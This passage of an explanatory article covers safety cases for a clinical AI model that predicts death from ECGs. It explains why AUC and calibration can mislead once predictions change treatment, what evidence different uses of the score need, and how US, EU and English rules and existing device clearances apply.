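Twenty more patients die, but the AUC rises because the two groups now differ more. Someone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUC of a harmful model could rise by more than 0.1.

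On a ward, the patient might be a frail woman with pneumonia. Because her risk score is high, her doctor decides that intensive care would be futile, and she dies. The lack of treatment makes a survivable illness look hopeless, which is the reverse of the asthma problem, where good treatment made asthma look safe.

The harm could also fall on people who already get worse care. If a group of patients has had poor treatment in the past, an accurate model will predict a high risk of death for patients in that group. Doctors who withhold treatment because of that prediction will keep the group's death rate high, and the next model will be trained on those deaths.

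Doctors sometimes use forecasts this way on purpose. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that is unlikely to help. Whether that is right depends on how much the treatment would help those patients, which a survival forecast doesn't estimate.

### Why a good alert can look like a failing model

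An alert that saves lives makes the model look less accurate. If it lowers the death rate among flagged patients from 23% to 16%, roughly as in the Taiwanese trial, the flag's AUC drops from 0.73 to 0.68. A hospital that had decided to switch the model off when this AUC fell below 0.70 would then lose alerts that were preventing 7 deaths per 1,000 patients.

Whether a change in AUC is good or bad news depends on who got the treatment before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the possibilities:

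| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | High-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody treated | Low-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Only low-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |

The ward alert resembles the case in the first row, and the radiotherapy example is the case in the last row. The proofs assume a simple setting with two types of patient, the same treatment for everyone beforehand and no change in the mix of patients. On a real ward, care already varies, and a fall in AUC could also come from a new ECG machine. The hospital can't tell from the AUC alone which of these has happened.

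Good calibration is not a reliable sign of success either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has been useless for their decisions. For example, if the model gives flagged patients a 23% risk of death and 23% of them still die once doctors receive its alerts, the alerts have not reduced deaths.

The hospital should therefore monitor deaths against a comparison group, such as hospitals still waiting for the system. It could also withhold alerts for a small random share of patients while it is uncertain whether the alerts help locally. Withholding them gets harder to defend as the evidence of benefit grows.

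The hospital can also monitor things that the alert can't have changed, such as patients' blood pressure at the time of their first ECG, before any doctor got a message. If flagged patients used to have low blood pressure much more often than unflagged patients and no longer do, the explanation is a change in either the patients or the model's input, not a successful alert.

### What opacity changes in the case

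Not knowing how the model works doesn't weaken a trial's evidence that alerts reduce deaths on average under the trial's conditions, because that evidence is a count of deaths. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) argues more generally that explainability isn't necessary for the other qualities people want from a model, and that the benefits of explainability still have to be proven in practice.

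Opacity does weaken any claim about how the model will perform in new conditions. Suppose a readable model adds points for a fast heartbeat. A safety engineer can see that drugs that slow the heart might hide a patient's danger, and can test for this before the hospital uses the model. With an ECG network, the engineer can still test the effect of these drugs, but cannot know whether heart rate affects the score or what else to test. The six hazards above are only those somebody has thought of. The hospital can partly make up for this by keeping its claim narrow and retesting after any change.

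Opacity also makes it harder to spot a wrong score in one patient. AMLAS lets a team set less demanding requirements for a model if something else in the system would catch its errors, and developers often say the doctor would. On a ward, the doctor can catch false alarms by examining the flagged patients, but is much less likely to catch missed patients, because without an alert nobody has a reason to check them. The safety case should therefore assume that the doctor will catch few of the model's misses, and rely on the ward's ordinary observations to catch them.

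### From a heart scan to limiting treatment

A safety case for one use doesn't carry over to another, even if the model and its accuracy are the same.

| Use of a high score | Harm if it is wrong | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Order a heart ultrasound | Lost time and some worry | Local accuracy, and scans that find treatable disease often enough |
| Alert a ward doctor | Attention and beds go to the wrong patients | A randomised trial that counts deaths, then monitoring |
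| Implant a defibrillator | Surgery, infection, unnecessary shocks | A randomised trial of the device in patients chosen by the score |
| Limit treatment | The death of someone who could have lived | More than any accuracy figure can provide |

If the score is used to decide who gets a defibrillator, a safety case would have to show that the device helps those patients enough to justify the surgery, as well as that the score predicts sudden death. In the Swedish records, the device appeared to lower the yearly rate of sudden death in high-risk patients by about 3.6 percentage points. If that estimate is right, surgeons would implant about 28 devices for each sudden death avoided in the first year. The other 27 patients would take the risks of surgery without that benefit during the year. The estimate is uncertain because doctors chose who got a device.

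Limiting treatment is a different kind of use. Suppose a much better model than any described so far had a positive predictive value of 90%. If doctors withheld intensive care from 100 patients it had flagged, about ten of them would have lived with the usual care. Many of those ten would now die, and their deaths would be recorded as correct predictions. The 90% also reflects past care, when doctors may already have withheld treatment from some patients. Doctors need to know each patient's chance of survival with full treatment.

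A trial that randomly withheld treatment from patients who wanted it would be very hard to justify, so the evidence for this use may never exist, and the hospital should exclude that use. Using a high score as a reason to ask patients what care they want, or to offer palliative care alongside their treatment, is much safer because it takes nothing away from them.

### The American rules

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 keeps some decision-support software outside the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

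1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal or a pattern of measurements.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation.

Under the FDA's current guidance on these conditions, published in January 2026, measuring the repeated complexes on an ECG or detecting an abnormal rhythm counts as analysing a signal. An ECG mortality model that reads the trace therefore fails the first condition and is a device. Explaining the model better would not change this, because software must meet all four conditions to avoid being classed as a device.

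Two of the FDA's examples are programs that predict death. The first estimates the risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, using clinical facts and published evidence, to help plan care. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for it. The second uses nearly real-time body measurements to predict death in hospital, so that staff can step up care immediately. The FDA will still regulate that one, because urgent decisions leave little time for independent review. A ward alert is closer to the second.

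A readable formula might stay outside the device rules if it used the standard ECG items and was meant for planned care rather than urgent alerts. Another FDA example is software that looks for heart attacks using findings already written in an ECG report. That software fails the third and fourth conditions because it gives a specific and urgent diagnosis, but it doesn't fail the first.

When a developer seeks the exemption for its software, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the software's purpose, its inputs, the data behind it and the results of its validation. The FDA also recommends that the output point out relevant facts about the patient, including what isn't known. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) would call most of this transparency, meaning information about a model's structure, training data and performance. It uses "explainability" for the reasons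 behind a single prediction. The developer of an opaque ECG model could supply nearly everything on the FDA's list, and a hospital could reasonably ask for it even though the exemption doesn't apply.

### The European and British rules

The European Union already regulates medical software under its medical device law. Its AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging and human oversight. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that a political agreement of May 2026 confirmed that these duties also cover AI medical devices.

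The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments, whose final text is summarised in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, they moved the deadline for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same new date. The December 2027 deadline in many news reports is for other high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

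England comes closest to asking for the kind of case outlined above. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes two standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, whose evidence includes a clinical safety case report and a hazard log, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use the software. The division makes sense for an ECG alert, since a manufacturer can't know how many intensive care beds a particular hospital has.

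Health organisations must "have regard to" these standards, which is a weaker duty than having to comply with them. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow for a stricter duty, including for IT suppliers, and NHS England expects to use these powers in future versions of the standards. It accepts that the current versions, from 2018, don't adequately address the risks of AI. A consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

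Researchers quoted by BMJ Group (2026) conclude that NHS organisations in England are "systematically failing to comply" with digital safety standards. A better standard for AI would not help much if hospitals failed to comply with it too. AMLAS could fill part of the gap in standards for AI, and the consultancy 8fold Governance reports in *Version 2 of DCB0129 and DCB0160* that the NHS has pointed to it as a reference.

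### Has any regulator authorised an ECG model to predict death?

No regulator is known to have authorised a neural network that uses an ECG to forecast death from any cause. The known American clearances are for finding or forecasting particular diseases. NewYork-Presbyterian (2026) announced in June that the FDA had cleared EchoNext, which looks for structural heart disease. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) shows that Tempus ECG-PH was cleared in August for high blood pressure in the lungs' arteries. DAIC (2026) reported that Anumana has clearances for the same condition and for cardiac amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart.

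Many such models fall into an FDA category for software that suggests the likelihood of a heart or blood vessel disease so that doctors can investigate further. According to the definition reproduced in AI Analytics' *Cardiovascular Machine Learning-Based Notification Software*, the software identifies a single condition. A mortality model would not fit, because death from any cause is not a single condition. The intended use can also exclude ruling out a disease. For example, Viz HCM, which detects a thickening of the heart muscle, is not meant to rule that disease out, according to Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380*.

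Some authorised software makes forecasts. Tempus ECG-AF, cleared in 2024, looks for signs linked to atrial fibrillation within the next year in patients aged 65 or over, according to MPO's *FDA OKs Tempus ECG-AF AI-Based Algorithm to Identify AFib Risk* (2024). A heart monitor can later confirm that forecast. Ang's *South Korea clears VUNO's AI cardiac arrest prediction device for use* describes DeepCARS, which predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs, such as blood pressure, rather than from an ECG. The FDA also has a category for software that predicts cardiovascular events from vital signs, but this software must not direct treatment by itself, according to Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2210*.

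The FDA has accepted an ECG test as a predictor of sudden death risk, but it is a much older and simpler kind of test than an AI model. Cambridge Heart's *Revised 510k Summary MTWA OEM Module* (2010) describes a device that measures T-wave alternans, which are tiny beat-to-beat differences in the T wave. According to the summary, in patients with a known, suspected or possible risk of dangerous heart rhythms, a positive result "predicts increased risk" of one or of sudden death. The FDA had cleared the same wording for an earlier device in October 2001, according to a record copied by Innolitics.

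This test is transparent. Its definition sets out what counts as positive, including a difference of 1.9 microvolts that appears at a heart rate of 110 or less and persists at higher rates, so another engineer could check each step. Even so, the test is intended only to supplement the patient's history and other results, which a qualified physician must review. The FDA cleared the 2010 version because it was substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. That clearance does not show that patients who have the test live longer.

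A network that forecasts death may be closest to authorisation in Taiwan. Tundra Space's *AI-ECG for One-Year Mortality Risk Prediction*, a copy of a registry record, describes medical device software developed to predict death from heart disease within a year. Researchers planned to test it on past ECGs from three hospitals, with 461,982 patients enrolled and a target AUC above 0.80. The record does not show whether Taiwan's regulator has authorised it. The proposed use is long-term planning outside emergencies, so even a successful test would not make a safety case for the ward alert.
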